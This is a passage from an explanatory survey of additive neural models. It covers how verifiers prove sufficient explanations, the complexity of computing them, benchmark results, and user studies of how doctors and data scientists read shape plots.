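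The method relies on the simple form of step functions, for which the loss has a single minimum once the positions of the steps are fixed. This is not guaranteed for neural sub-models. Retraining them from different random starts yields some good models but may miss large parts of the full set of good models, since networks of the same kind tend to learn similar curves.

Zhang and colleagues think that giving experts several models is currently the best compromise when the aim is to understand the data, but that one identifiable model is enough when the main aim is to automate decisions predictably. A refused loan applicant is in the second situation. The lender used one network, and its curves explain the refusal even if another equally accurate network would have approved the loan. The applicant might still want to know that such a network exists, which the first network's curves don't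 show.

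## Proving what the sub-models do

A refused applicant may also want to know which facts were enough to determine the decision. In the loan network, the applicant's score was −0.2, just below the zero needed for approval. Suppose a change of up to 5,000 dollars in income can raise this score by at most 0.1, and a change of up to three percentage points in the debt share can raise it by at most 0.05. Together, these changes can raise the score to at most −0.05. The two late payments therefore guarantee a refusal for every income and debt share within those ranges.

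This claim covers infinitely many possible applicants, so testing cannot establish it. It needs a proof, which is much easier to produce for some additive networks than for others.

### Sufficient explanations

The late payments are a sufficient explanation of the refusal. This is a set of inputs which, held at their values, guarantees the same decision however the other inputs vary within a stated range. In symbols, a set $S$ is sufficient for the input $x$ if

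$$f(x_S;\, z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every permitted } z$$

where $f$ is the yes-or-no decision, the inputs in $S$ keep their values from $x$, and the other inputs are free to take theirs from $z$. The permitted range may be everything the system accepts, or a neighbourhood in which each free input moves by at most some radius $\epsilon$.

The complete set of inputs is always sufficient, but it explains nothing, so researchers look for small sets. Some methods stop when removing any remaining input would make the set insufficient. It is harder to find the smallest sufficient explanation, which has the fewest inputs.

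A contrastive explanation, the counterpart of a sufficient one, is a set of inputs that could reverse the decision if they changed. A set is contrastive exactly when the remaining inputs are not sufficient. For the refused applicant, the late payments are sufficient, and they are also contrastive because a clean record would raise the score to 1.0.

### How a verifier works

A network verifier is a program that takes a network, a range of inputs and a claim about the output. It either proves the claim for the whole range or finds an input for which the claim is false.

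A tiny network might compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. The first unit outputs between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so their difference must lie between −0.5 and 1. A program can calculate bounds like these very quickly, layer by layer, but they are loose, because the true output stays between 0 and 0.5.

To tighten the bounds, the program considers each combination of on and off units separately. Below 0.5, only the first unit is on, and the output is $x$. Above 0.5, both are on, and the output is $x - (x - 0.5) = 0.5$. Within each combination the network is linear, so its extremes are easy to find, but 100 units have $2^{100}$ combinations. Modern verifiers such as α,β-CROWN use fast bounds to avoid examining most of them, but they are still very slow in the worst case.

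### Easy and hard problems

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem. In polynomial time, doubling the size multiplies the work by no more than a fixed factor. The harder classes that matter here are:

- NP, where a "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check. "Can a permitted change reverse this decision?" is an example, because the change itself is the proof.
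- coNP, where a "no" has such a proof. "Is this set sufficient?" is an example, because one counterexample refutes it.
- $\Sigma_2^P$, which includes questions like "Is there a sufficient set of at most three inputs?" Naming a set doesn't settle the matter quickly, because checking that it is sufficient is itself hard.
- #P, which contains counting problems such as "How many of the possible applicants would this network approve?"

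A problem is hard for a class if a fast method for solving it would yield fast methods for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe no such methods exist. Hardness concerns the worst case, so many individual cases may still be easy.

### What a table of outputs makes easy

Bassan and colleagues worked out how hard it is to compute several kinds of explanation for additive models in which each sub-model takes one input. The table gives their main results. "Easy" means computable in polynomial time, and "hard" means coNP-hard or #P-hard.

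| Inputs | Sub-models | Smallest sufficient explanation | Is an input redundant? | Shapley values of the score | Shapley values of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few listed values each | Any kind | Easy | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| Continuous | Splines | Easy | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Continuous | Neural networks | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |

When each input takes only a few listed values, the smallest sufficient explanation is easy to find for any kind of sub-model. A program runs each sub-model on every value of its input and records its lowest and highest contributions. With 20 inputs of five values each, this takes 100 evaluations, although there are about 95 trillion possible applicants. The program uses only the sub-models' outputs, so explaining a neural network takes no more evaluations than explaining a spline, though each evaluation may take longer.

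Continuous inputs can't be listed, but a spline consists of simple polynomial pieces whose extremes follow from a formula. A neural network has no such formula in general, and that is why the last row of the table is hard. (Bassan and colleagues put boosted trees in the same row. This is surprising, since a sum of one-input trees changes only at the trees' thresholds, and trying one value in each gap should find its extremes quickly.)

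Bassan and colleagues suggest that designers can make hard cases easy by sorting each input into brackets. The deployed network must then use the same brackets, because a proof about a model that takes income in steps of 5,000 dollars doesn't cover one that takes the exact figure.

The additive structure also makes it easier to find the smallest sufficient explanation. For an ordinary network with listed input values, this problem is as hard as any in $\Sigma_2^P$. For an additive network with continuous inputs, it is still hard but belongs to a lower complexity class. Checking whether a given set is sufficient is equally hard for both.

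### Redundant inputs and Shapley values

An input is redundant if changing it never alters anyone's decision. Checking this is hard even when the sub-models' values are listed, which makes most of the other problems easy. Suppose an input contributes either 0 or −1 and all other contributions are whole numbers. The input can alter a decision only if some combination of the other inputs brings the rest of the score to exactly zero. With 30 other yes-or-no inputs there are over a billion combinations, and determining whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total is a classic hard problem.

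Continuous splines avoid this difficulty. Their sum takes every value between its lowest and its highest, so any input whose contribution varies can change the decision for someone, unless the network gives everyone the same answer. To tell whether an input can affect the decision in such a network, a program therefore only has to check whether that input's spline is flat.

A Shapley value is an input's average effect on the output when someone reveals the inputs one at a time, in random order. If the inputs are independent, the Shapley value for an additive score is simply

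$$\phi_i = \beta_i f_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\beta_i f_i\bigr]$$

which is the centred contribution. A reader who has the centred contributions already has the Shapley values, and the only work is to average each sub-model's output. For continuous neural sub-models, even that average can be hard to compute exactly.

Shapley values for the yes-or-no decision are harder to compute, because an input's effect depends on how often the other inputs leave the score close to zero. Rounding the contributions can help. If every contribution is a multiple of 0.1 and the total always stays between −10 and 10, only 201 totals are possible, so a program can keep a table of how often each one occurs and update it one input at a time. For 20 inputs with five values each, this takes about 20,000 steps.

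### How one input can hide a hard problem

A network with a single input can be hard to analyse. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) proves this by building a sub-model that splits its one input into binary digits and treats each digit as the answer to a yes-or-no question. The rest of the sub-model counts how many of a list of conditions the answers satisfy, so its highest output is the largest number of conditions that any set of answers can satisfy at once. Finding that number is a well-known hard problem. Thirty digits cover the whole numbers from 0 to 1,073,741,823, so even a small network can have a curve with about a billion points to compare.

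This construction needs many layers because it extracts the digits one at a time. The sub-models that people train in practice are much shallower. In a ReLU network with one input, a layer of $m$ units can cut each straight piece of the curve into at most $m + 1$ pieces. The standard sub-model, with hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, therefore has at most 65 × 65 × 33 = 139,425 pieces. Its extremes lie at the kinks or at the ends of the range, so a program could find them by checking all of those points. The hardness result limits what any method can guarantee for every possible sub-model, but it is a weak reason to expect trouble with an ordinary one.

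### Finding the smallest explanation

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues also give an algorithm for neural additive models. For an approved applicant, it uses each input's worst drop, which is the most that the input can lower the score within its permitted range. No two sub-models share an input, so the drops add up. A set is sufficient if the worst drops of the free inputs total no more than the score. For a refused applicant, the algorithm uses each input's greatest rise instead.

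Suppose that the score is 2.4 and that the worst drops for inputs 1 to 4 are 2.3, 1.3, 0.9 and 0.3. The result of freeing inputs one at a time depends on the order:

| Order | Inputs freed | Lowest possible score | Inputs held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest drop first | 4 and 3 | 2.4 − 0.3 − 0.9 = 1.2 | {1, 2} |
| Input 1 first | 1 | 2.4 − 2.3 = 0.1 | {2, 3, 4} |

After freeing inputs 4 and 3, the program must stop, because freeing input 2 would take the score to −0.1. A greedy search that frees input 1 first has only 0.1 left, and even the smallest remaining drop would take the score to −0.2, so it ends with three inputs, none of which can be removed. The two-input explanation is the smallest possible, because if only input 1 is held, the other inputs' drops total 2.5, and holding any other single input leaves a larger total.

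Freeing the inputs with the smallest worst drops first always gives a smallest possible explanation. In any sufficient set, swapping a held input for a free one with a larger worst drop raises the lowest possible score, so the set stays sufficient. Repeating these swaps turns the set into the inputs with the largest worst drops, without changing its size.

The difficulty is that nobody knows the exact drops in advance. The algorithm therefore has three steps:

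1. Bound. For each sub-model, the program starts with a rough lower and upper limit on the lowest output. It asks the verifier whether the output always stays above the midpoint, and each answer halves the gap. Ten answers shrink a gap of 4 to about 0.004. The program can do this for all the sub-models in parallel.
2. Sort. As soon as the limits for different inputs no longer overlap, the program can rank the worst drops without knowing them exactly.
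3. Search. The program tests whether holding the top half of the list is sufficient, then keeps halving. In the example, {1, 2} passes and {1} fails, so two tests are enough. These tests use the whole network, because the limits give the drops only approximately.

With 23 inputs, there are over eight million possible sets. A greedy search needs 23 tests of the whole network, while this algorithm needs about five, plus faster tests of single sub-models. Three sub-model tests per input were often enough to sort the list. Inputs with nearly equal drops take longer to separate. In an experiment with two almost identical sub-models, sorting took 7.6 seconds when their outputs differed by 0.1 and 36.6 seconds when they differed by a ten-millionth.

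### Sizes and run times

Bassan and colleagues compared the algorithm with two greedy searches on three datasets. One search tries the inputs in their listed order, and the other starts with those to which the prediction is least sensitive. Each cell gives the average number of inputs held and the average time.

| Dataset | Inputs | New algorithm | Greedy, listed order | Greedy, least sensitive first |
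|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30 | 4.0 (36 s) | 16.6 (635 s) | 16.3 (637 s) |
| Credit | 20 | 3.8 (133 s) | 12.4 (474 s) | 3.8 (408 s) |
| Home-equity loans (HELOC) | 23 | 5.6 (318 s) | 15.6 (146 s) | 9.5 (250 s) |

The new algorithm gave the shortest explanations on all three datasets, although it barely beat the better greedy search on the credit data. It was slower than both greedy searches on the home-equity data. The time limit was 600 seconds, so the greedy searches probably ran out of time in many cases on the breast cancer data, which may explain part of the difference in length there.

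The sizes also depend on the radius, which is how far each free input can move on the normalised scale. On the home-equity data, the average explanation held 2.8 inputs at a radius of 0.1 and 5.6 at 0.5. On the breast cancer data, the average rose from 4.0 inputs at the radius used in the table, 0.01, to 9.8 at 0.5. A claim that four measurements settle the diagnosis therefore means little unless it states how far the other measurements can move.

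### What sampled curves miss

Most people plot a sub-model by calculating its output at many evenly spaced points and joining them. If the points are 0.001 apart, a dip 0.0008 wide can fit between two of them, however deep it is. Three ReLU units with large weights can produce such a dip.

A much smaller error can also invalidate an explanation. In the four-input example, suppose the sampled curve for input 2 shows a worst drop of 1.1 instead of the true 1.3. Freeing inputs 2, 3 and 4 appears to lower the score by at most 2.3 points, to 0.1, so input 1 alone looks sufficient. The largest possible drop is actually 2.5, so some permitted change reverses the decision.

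Bassan and colleagues tested this by replacing each verification query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. The verifier confirmed only 31% of the resulting explanations on the credit data and 25% on the home-equity data. The sampled explanations were shorter, averaging 2.7 and 3.0 inputs, and took only five to seven seconds to find.

Small errors in the plots can cause these failures, because a search for the smallest explanation frees as many inputs as the score allows, which can leave very little margin for error. Someone who only wants to know whether risk rises with age can safely use a sampled curve. But a guarantee requires finding the true extremes, either with a verifier or by calculating every kink.

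### When sub-models share inputs

The algorithm relies on each input having its own worst drop. If income appears in one sub-model with debt and in another with late payments, the effect of changing income depends on which other inputs are free to vary. Income must also have the same value in both sub-models.

Refaeli and colleagues proved that finding the smallest sufficient explanation is $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, as it is for an unrestricted network, even if no sub-model reads more than some fixed number of inputs. The theorem doesn't specify that number, so it leaves open whether the problem is this hard when sub-models read at most two inputs.

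This can happen even when the sub-models are easy to read. Refaeli and colleagues use yes-or-no inputs, and each sub-model is a plain AND rule, such as "steady job and clean record and no other loans". Suppose the score is −0.5 plus the number of rules an applicant satisfies, so that one rule is enough for approval. Proving that the network approves everybody then means showing that every possible applicant satisfies at least one rule, which is already hard with many overlapping rules of three conditions each. Fully explaining every sub-model would not remove this difficulty, which comes from how the sub-models combine.

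### Two ways around the hardness

Refaeli and colleagues first make the problem easier by asking for a stronger guarantee. They call a set strongly sufficient if the decision survives even when each sub-model may choose its own value for a free input that it shares with others. The worst drops then add up again, and a set is strongly sufficient if

$$\sum_{T} \Delta_T \le |F(x)|$$

where $F(x)$ is the score and $\Delta_T$ is the worst drop (or rise, for a refusal) of sub-model $T$ over its free inputs.

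Their example has two sub-models that share an input. When the input is 0, they output −2 and 3; when it is 1, they output 3 and −2. The score is 1 either way, so the input can safely vary. But taking the worst input value for each sub-model separately makes the score appear to fall to −4. The method would therefore hold this input fixed unnecessarily. Every strongly sufficient explanation is sufficient, but it may be longer than necessary.

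To find the smallest strongly sufficient set, the program computes bounds on the worst drop of each sub-model for every combination of its inputs that could be free. A sub-model with two inputs has three such combinations, and one with four has 15. An optimiser then chooses which inputs to hold fixed, solving the problem once with the lowest drops the bounds allow and once with the highest. The program tightens the bounds until both solutions hold the same number of inputs fixed.

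The second method keeps the ordinary guarantee but requires a sparse network. It merges all sub-models that share inputs, directly or through a chain. For example, a sub-model of income and debt and another of debt and late payments become one group with three inputs. No two groups share an input, so their worst drops add up exactly. The method is practical only if the groups stay small, because a group of 15 inputs has 32,767 combinations to bound, and chains can quickly link most of the inputs.

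Groups of inputs can also be small without a set limit on their size. When Refaeli and colleagues used an interaction-detection method to choose the sub-models for two medical datasets, the largest groups had three or four inputs, and the program explained every test case. These networks were about three percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks used to choose the sub-models.

### Nine benchmarks

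Refaeli and colleagues tested both methods on nine datasets, using one network with a sub-model for every pair of inputs and another with sub-models for a sparse selection of pairs. The table gives the average share of inputs that each method held fixed, alongside the result from the better of two greedy searches on the same network.

| Dataset | All pairs, strong guarantee | All pairs, best greedy | Sparse pairs, new method | Sparse pairs, best greedy |
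|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 25.7% | 45.2% | 19.5% | 23.7% |
| Bike sharing | 33.5% | 36.3% | 23.5% | 29.1% |
| Breast cancer | 4.0% | 2.7% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| California housing | 19.7% | 16.0% | 15.7% | 15.8% |
| COMPAS | 50.6% | 39.9% | 19.7% | 23.7% |
| Diabetes | 10.2% | 9.8% | 8.8% | 9.7% |
| German credit | 64.9% | 73.9% | 31.3% | 54.8% |
| Heart disease | 29.1% | 27.1% | 18.9% | 24.5% |
| HELOC | 38.4% | 72.0% | 21.1% | 55.2% |

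The sparse method gave the shortest explanations on all nine datasets, though sometimes by very little, and was fastest on seven. The method with the strong guarantee was fastest on eight but gave the shortest explanations on only four. On two datasets with eight inputs each, Refaeli and colleagues could also find the true smallest explanations by brute force. The strong guarantee made the average explanation about a third longer for diabetes (0.82 inputs instead of 0.62) and a quarter longer for house prices.

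Many of the greedy searches ran out of time. For the German credit network with all pairs, the search in listed order finished for only four of 200 applicants, so its average size there is a poor estimate of what it would have been if every search had finished.

Choosing a sparse network can shorten explanations without reducing accuracy. On the German credit data, both kinds of network were 72.5% accurate, but the sparse network's explanations were less than half as long. On COMPAS, the sparse network was slightly more accurate, and its explanations averaged 2.6 inputs instead of 6.6. Part of the difference in length comes from the stronger guarantee, but the sparse networks also had shorter greedy explanations, which use the ordinary guarantee.

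Networks with no interactions are even faster to explain. On the heart disease data, an explanation took about one second without interactions, 131 seconds with all pairs and 183 seconds with sparse pairs, though all three kinds of network had the same accuracy. Larger sub-models quickly become impractical. For bicycle rentals, the average time rose from 243 seconds with pairs to 914 seconds with sets of three. With sets of four, the program produced a usable explanation within an hour for only 32% of the test cases.

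### What a certificate explains

For one patient in the heart disease data, the network predicts no heart disease, and the program returns five of the 13 inputs as the explanation: the type of chest pain, the resting electrocardiogram, whether exercise causes angina, the slope of one segment of the electrocardiogram during exercise, and the thalassaemia status. The prediction stays the same however the other eight inputs vary within the permitted range. A greedy search returns eight inputs for the same patient. Refaeli and colleagues add that no explanation with four or fewer inputs exists, but their method establishes this only for the strong guarantee, so a shorter explanation with the ordinary guarantee might exist.

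The doctor now knows which facts are enough to determine the prediction, but still needs the contributions and curves to learn whether exercise-induced angina raises or lowers the risk, and by how much.

A sufficient explanation can also leave out the main reason for a decision. Suppose an applicant's high income contributes 3.0 points, and the income curve is flat for 10,000 dollars on either side. Within that range, income has a worst drop of zero, so the algorithm frees it first. The explanation won't mention income, even though the lender would have refused the applicant without those 3.0 points. Worst drops measure how sensitive the score is to changes near the applicant's values, not how much each value contributed.

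In the extreme case, an explanation contains no inputs. For breast cancer, the sparse method held an average of 1.6% of the 30 inputs fixed, or about half an input per patient. This means it held none fixed for at least half of the patients, because no permitted change could reverse their predictions. An empty explanation is useful evidence that a prediction is stable, but it doesn't show the patient what the prediction depends on.

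Widening the range makes the guarantee more informative but the explanation longer. When Refaeli and colleagues let the continuous inputs in the heart disease data vary over their whole range, the average explanation grew from 3.8 inputs to 8.0. Such a proof may cover combinations of inputs that never occur in a real patient. These can't make the guarantee false, but they can force the program to hold more inputs fixed than any real case would require.

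None of these proofs explains how a sub-model's weights produce its output. Two sub-models with the same curve have the same worst drops, even if their weights differ. The verifier uses the weights, and may work through thousands of on-off combinations of hidden units, but it returns only an answer about the outputs.

A network's size limits this approach more than its opacity does. Bassan and Katz co-wrote all three of these papers, so the run times come largely from one research group. They also concern small networks trained on tables of at most 30 inputs. Refaeli and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers still can't handle state-of-the-art networks. A lender can now prove facts about a sub-model whose input is the number of late payments, but a hospital could not expect to do the same for a language model that reads a patient's history.

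## What people understand from the parts

A plot of a one-input sub-model's curve shows everything the sub-model can contribute to a score, but it helps only people who read it correctly. Researchers have tested how well people do this by showing them plots of additive models and asking them to predict an output, find a mistake or judge the model. Most of the plots came from models built from trees or splines, not neural networks. Because readers see only the curve, the results should carry over to neural sub-models whose curves are about as smooth or jagged as those tested.

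### The effort of reading a curve

Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, asked 57 people to rate the mental effort of reading curves on a scale from 1 to 9. Participants first had to answer five questions about line graphs correctly, and 26 of the 83 recruits failed. The 144 curves came from three kinds of additive model, one of which uses neural networks, but the published results combine all three.

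The best predictor of effort was the number of turning points, $n$, which counts every peak and valley:

$$\text{effort} = 1.724 + 1.377 \ln(1+n)$$

This formula explains 86.4% of the variance in the average ratings. The late-payment curve is flat, drops once and is flat again, so it has no turning points and a predicted effort of 1.7. A U-shaped curve for blood pressure gets 2.7, and a curve with 50 turning points gets 7.1. The first turning point adds almost one point of effort, but the twelfth adds only 0.11.

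A large network can therefore be easy to read. A ReLU sub-model may join dozens of straight segments and still have no turning points if its output only rises. The formula can miss complexity, though, because a staircase with 30 upward steps also has no turning points. The ratings measure only the effort of following a line, because Kruschel and colleagues removed all labels from the plots. However, in a preliminary analysis, they found that more people misread values from the curves with a high predicted effort.

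A real model has several curves. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, timed 305 online workers as they memorised displays of a house-price model with 4, 8 or 12 inputs. Reading time grew with the number of graphs and their complexity. But each section of a curve between turning points added less time than a whole straight-line graph did, which suggests that people take in several sections at once. The displays, together with the workers' age and recall, explained only about a third of the variance in the logarithm of reading time.

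### Curves or coefficients

In their main experiment, Abdul and colleagues showed each worker one of three displays for predicting house prices:

- a linear model, with a bar for each coefficient
- an additive model made of splines, with a grid of curves
- a mixture, with curves for a few inputs and bars for others

The workers studied the display and then reproduced parts of it from memory. Afterwards they saw it again and answered questions about how much the price would change if an input went from one value to another.

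People made the smallest errors on these questions with the curves, larger ones with the mixture, and the largest with the linear model's coefficients, which one worker complained left too much of the arithmetic to the reader. But the curves took longest to read, and people remembered them least accurately. The mixture was as quick to read and as easy to remember as the linear model. It is unclear which display people found easiest to understand, because the curves rank last in the paper's statistical test but the linear model ranks last in its summary.

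Only 398 of the 1,858 workers who attempted the survey passed its chart-reading test, so the results describe people who are good with charts. A refused loan applicant may not read charts as well, and Abdul and colleagues conclude that most lay users aren't qualified enough to interpret such explanations.

Tan and colleagues tested 50 people, all doctoral students in technical subjects or graduates who had taken a machine learning course. Each person saw one simpler model that imitated a neural network for predicting demand for rental bicycles. The additive version was built from trees, so its curves only approximated the network they were meant to explain.

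| Result | Five curves | Decision tree, four levels | Two curves | Two coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named the two most important inputs in order | 75% | 58% | 100% | 83% |
| Mentioned high demand at rush hour | 42% | 0% | 29% | 0% |
| Calculated the effect of a change in temperature | 33% | 25% | 14% | 83% |
| Found an error in the data | 33% | 8% | – | – |
| Average time (minutes) | 11.7 | 17.5 | 7.2 | 5.2 |

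The groups in the first two columns had about 12 people each and the others had six or seven each, so 14% is probably one person.

Of the participants who saw five curves, 75% described peaks in the morning and late afternoon, including those who mentioned rush hour. Everyone who saw the two coefficients said that demand rises with the hour. They read the linear model correctly, but a single coefficient for the hour can't represent two peaks.

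Tan and colleagues' results for calculating a change seem to contradict those of Abdul and colleagues, since the coefficients did far better than the curves. The scoring may explain much of the difference. Tan and colleagues counted exact answers, which are easy to get by multiplying but hard to read from a graph. Abdul and colleagues measured each answer's distance from the correct one, so a rough reading of a curve still earned credit. Their linear display also had more coefficients, which readers had to take from a chart.

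Both experiments compare an additive model with a separate linear model, whose coefficients multiply the inputs themselves, so neither directly tests whether an additive network's curves explain it better than its coefficients do. A direct test, which none of the studies described here ran, would show one group an additive neural network's curves and another group only the same network's coefficients or importance scores. The second group would have to guess the answers to most questions about how changing an input changes the output, but might do as well as the first at other tasks, such as naming the most important input.

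The best display probably depends on the task. Data scientists who tried *Gamut*, an interactive display for additive models, had different reasons for interpreting a model and often had to balance simplicity against completeness.

### From the score to a probability

Even readers who understand every contribution may not know what it does to a probability. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* reports a study in which 36 AI researchers and practitioners at a bank saw the coefficients of small logistic models with two inputs. Given one pair of input values and the model's output, they had to predict how the output would change when one of the values changed. They could usually tell the direction. For the size of the change, they chose from four approximate answers and "don't know". "Don't know" was the most common response, and correct answers were the least common.

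The same people did much better with a linearised version of each model, which replaces the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0 and 1:

$$p = \tfrac12 + \frac{\text{score}}{5.2}$$

Their success rate on the size of the change was between 23 and 50 percentage points higher. Nobody had told them what kind of model they were looking at, so part of the difficulty was working out the logistic curve from a few examples. People who knew the formula and had a calculator would presumably have done better.

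In the loan example, a clean record adds 1.2 to the score, which the linearised model converts to 23 percentage points. The refused applicant's chance of repayment would rise from 46% to 69%, compared with 45% to 73% in the original model. The much richer applicant's would rise from 88% to 100%, where the linearised model caps it. The original model gives that applicant a 96% chance, and the difference could matter to a lender. The linearised model ranks applicants almost as well as the original, with a loss in AUC of about 0.003 for additive models on credit and bankruptcy data. The experiment used only straight-line effects, so it is unclear how much linearising would help people reading curves.

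### Doctors reading curves and heat maps

Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) tested doctors, who might have to approve such a model, in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*. Twelve doctors at a German university hospital examined four curves and four heat maps from a tree-based model of deaths in intensive care. Their only preparation was a ten-minute video about the method.

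The doctors read individual values correctly 91% of the time. They also correctly judged 83% of statements about the plots, such as whether the lowest risk occurs at around 20 breaths per minute. Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 83% is equivalent to knowing two thirds of the answers and guessing the rest. The median doctor nevertheless felt "certain" of understanding the plots. Hegselmann and colleagues conclude that doctors can interpret these models, but warn that they may overestimate how well they do so.

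The doctors also had to decide whether each plotted curve belonged in the final model. Their agreement was 0.01, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Hegselmann and colleagues think the doctors had different standards. Some rejected any curve that conflicted with their medical knowledge, while others kept most curves and planned to treat the predictions with caution. If so, explaining the sub-models better would not have settled the disagreement. A hospital that wants doctors to delete or redraw bad curves needs a rule for which curves are bad.

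Heat maps were about as easy to understand as curves, which is surprising because they contain much more information. The comparison may make heat maps look easier than they are, because the research team chose the four maps from 34 for their relevant medical content. The team's impression was that heat maps are often harder to interpret, and the doctors made seven complaints about maps with weak signals and no sharp borders.

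Readers with more experience also struggle with interactions. *FINCH* (2025) describes a test of a tool that displays interactions in black-box models. The participants all had a lot of experience with machine learning, and they found the display of interaction effects the hardest part. One also mistook the display of uncertainty for the uncertainty of the model's prediction, a mistake readers could easily make with the bands around an additive model's curves.

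### Mistakes in plain view

Supporters of additive models often point out that a curve can reveal a flaw in the data, as the sudden drop at 332 did in the intensive care model. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether data scientists notice such flaws when nobody points them out. In census data on income, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with the average, 38. The model's age curve then had a spike at 38.

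Eleven data scientists explored the data and the model, and only four noticed that something was wrong with age. One who had used the additive model wrote: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The average participant recognised 2.5 of the six common problems the study covered, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted. Only three of the eleven noticed that two inputs recorded the same information about education. Readers who miss such an overlap may underestimate the importance of both inputs.

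Six of the eleven participants used a tree-based additive model, and the other five used SHAP to explain a boosted-tree model. In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, those who used the additive model answered more questions correctly, felt more confident and reported less mental effort. This result favours the additive tool as a whole, but it doesn't show that curves are better than importance scores, because both tools displayed both.

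Kaur and colleagues shuffled the names of the inputs for about half of the people they surveyed, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident than the rest that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice a suspicion, and they rated the model just as ready for use. About two thirds of all the people surveyed gave the model a favourable rating.

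The plots showed the spike at age 38 accurately, and the people who missed the problem had seen them. Tracing the spike to hidden units would not have helped, as with the drop at 332. A note that 38 was the average age, or a chart showing how many people were exactly that age, probably would have helped.

### Inputs that mean something to the reader

Lipton's decomposability requires inputs that people understand, and the study of doctors shows how much work this can take. Hegselmann and colleagues started from a benchmark with 714 inputs, made up of six statistics over each of seven time periods for 17 measurements, such as heart rate. After discussions with clinicians, they kept only the mean and standard deviation of each measurement over 48 hours, which left 34 inputs. The AUC fell from 0.872 to 0.851.

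Some of the remaining inputs made little sense. The standard deviation of a patient's height is meaningless, and so is that of a coma score, because the score only ranks patients by how responsive they are. The team left such plots out of the test. Even so, the doctors made the most reading errors on the one-input curves for standard deviations. Unfamiliar inputs may be the reason, but these inputs also tended to have intervals too narrow to see on the screen, and the study can't separate the two causes. An experiment that showed the same curves with familiar and unfamiliar labels could do so.

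Familiar inputs can also be hard to interpret separately. The model had one curve for the total coma score and one for each of the eye-opening, speech and movement scores that add up to it. When a patient's eye-opening score improves by one point, so does the total. A doctor who wants to know how this changes the predicted risk has to read both curves and add the changes.
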